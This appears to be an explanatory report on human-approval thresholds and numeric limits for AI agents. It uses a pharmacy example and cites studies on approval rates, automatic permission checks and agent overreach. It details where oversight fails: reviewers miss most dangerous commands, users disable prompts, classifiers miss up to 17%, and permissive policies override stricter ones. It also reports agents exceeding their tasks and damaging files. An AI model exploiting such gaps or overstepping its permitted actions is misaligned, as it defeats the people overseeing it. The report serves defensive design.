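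Governments have mostly used words rather than numbers to describe when a person must approve an agent's action. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents in May with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, it recommends keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Singapore announced a framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its digital regulator, IMDA, wants human approval at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. An organisation still has to choose a unit for measuring impact and the threshold at which an action counts as high-impact.

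### How often people approve

The audits are a good idea because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rates alone don't prove carelessness.

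In a more worrying controlled study, a research vendor hired by Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

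People were more cautious in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When an agent requested actions that went beyond its task, they approved 40.3% when they reviewed requests themselves, 46.1% with an automatic mode, and 66.8% when they had written their own permission policies. Participants in the last group saw only the actions that their policies referred to them, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. But the policies also blocked less overreach overall than prompts did.

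Frequent prompts can lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

A lower threshold can therefore catch less harm. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 actions a day under a low threshold, four of them harmful, and only ten under a high threshold, two of them harmful. At the rates in Anthropic's study, the reviewer would catch about 5% of the harmful actions under the low threshold, or 0.2 a day, and 17% under the high one, or 0.34 a day. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also suggests that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

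Reviewers may also do better if an operator asks them to approve a whole task and its total effects, rather than each action. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some who reject a plan may simply dislike it, but they are at least reading it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether an action can be undone.

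Automatic checks also make errors. The first stage of Anthropic's check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a more careful second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems.

### Setting the numbers

An operator can base a limit on the range seen in ordinary work. Du and colleagues set each limit at the 95th percentile of past harmless tasks, so about 5% of ordinary tasks exceed it. Using the 80th percentile or the maximum instead changed the success rate of attacks by less than half a percentage point, probably because the other controls stopped most attacks.

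So many alarms are practical in their system because each one prompts the agent, not a person, to reconsider. The system then raises the limit by half after each alarm. After six alarms, the limit is more than 11 times its original value, so this method can interrupt an agent that has gone wrong but can't cap the damage.

An agent's ordinary work is also a poor guide to harm. If an agent has been issuing wrong refunds for months, those refunds are part of its normal range. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a record of past approvals is no better a reason to raise a limit.

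Another method starts from the loss the organisation can bear. If $B$ is that loss and a mistake can continue for $t$ days before someone notices it, the daily limit is

$$K = \frac{B}{t}$$

Suppose the pharmacy can afford to lose €30,000 to wrong refunds and would notice them within six days. The limit is then €5,000 a day. If it checked its refunds only once every 30 days, the limit would be €1,000 a day, less than the €1,600 it normally refunds. The pharmacy would then have to check more often or have a person approve ordinary refunds.

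Ordinary work therefore gives the lowest practical limit, and the bearable loss gives the highest acceptable one.

Limits for employees are a convenient starting point because managers have already agreed to them. But they rely on people working slowly. If an employee may refund up to €200 per order and handles 60 orders a day, they can pay out at most €12,000 a day. An agent with the same limit could issue 3,000 wrong refunds of €40, a total of €120,000, within minutes. Du and colleagues add that employees fear the consequences of misconduct, which agents don't. An operator who copies an employee's limit should add a cap on the daily total.

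### Totals per task and per day

A total per task catches a single job that goes wrong, and a total per day catches many small jobs that add up. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service it is allowed to restart. Suppose each restart stops the pharmacy for 30 seconds, a loss of 15,000 user-minutes. Under a limit of 120,960 user-minutes, the agent could restart the service eight times before needing approval. If the operator kept only a total for each task, the agent could then start a new task and restart the service eight more times.

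As with payments, agents that can do the same harm must share one total. The system should update it in a single step before each action runs, as Muruaga requires, so that two agents can't both use the last €100.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, counts a payment against the limit as soon as it is approved. Once the system signs the payment, the amount stays counted even if the payment hasn't gone through, because the agent could still send it.

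Overlapping rules can undo a limit. *AESP* allows a payment if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so adding a stricter policy has no effect while a looser one remains. An operator who wants every limit to apply must require each action to pass all of them.

Some harm doesn't show up in totals. For example, an agent that repeatedly tries and fails to repair a service may stay below every limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes handing the problem to a person after repeated failures on the same object, or when a change doesn't help with the fault that prompted it.

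### A policy for the pharmacy

The pharmacy could set limits in four units, each applied to a running total over 24 hours:

| Unit | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 20,000 | Employees already need approval to email more than 1% of customers |
| User-minutes | 120,960 | 10% of the four-week error budget |
| Money paid out | €5,000 | The pharmacy can bear €30,000 and would notice within six days |
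| Patients whose sensitive records leave | 10 | Twice the number on the busiest normal day |

An action runs without approval if it stays within all four limits and needs approval if it exceeds any of them. Because reviewers miss so much, the system blocks any action that exceeds a limit more than tenfold, and anyone who still wants it done has to do it personally.

The table below gives each action's highest reading as a multiple of the limit in that unit, if nothing else has counted towards the totals that day:

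| Action | Limits halved | Limits as set | Limits doubled | Decision in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge expired logs (action 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Runs |
| Change a payment setting (action 2) | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Needs approval |
| Export prescription records (action 3) | 80 | 40 | 20 | Blocked |
| Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | 48 | 24 | 12 | Blocked |
| Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 179 | 89 | 45 | Blocked |

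The pharmacy could halve or double one limit or all four without changing any of the five decisions. For mistakes this large, the choice of units matters much more than the exact numbers.

The numbers matter for smaller actions:

| Action | Limits halved | Limits as set | Limits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 15,000 customers | Needs approval | Runs | Runs |
| Issue 70 refunds of €40 on a busy day | Needs approval | Runs | Runs |
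| Send 15 patients' prescriptions to a clinic | Needs approval | Needs approval | Runs |
| Change the payment setting, with automatic restoration after 3 minutes | Needs approval | Needs approval | Runs |
| Change the payment setting for 5% of customers first | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Halving the limits would interrupt ordinary work on busy days. Doubling them would let the agent make the self-restoring payment change, which is probably acceptable, but it would also let the agent send out 15 patients' prescriptions without review, which is unacceptable. The pharmacy should therefore adjust the limits separately. Doubling only the limit on customers would allow the payment change, which uses 90,000 user-minutes, and still require approval for the prescriptions.

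The refund and export decisions use exact readings, as long as the data labels are right, while the two outage decisions rely on forecasts. The payment change would escape review only if its forecast were below both 20,000 customers and 120,960 user-minutes. A moderate forecast error would not cause that, but a dependency map that omitted the payment setting could produce a forecast of zero. The system should treat any setting missing from the map as one that could stop the whole service for as long as the worst past outage. If that outage lasted six hours, the change would be blocked until someone recorded what the setting affects.
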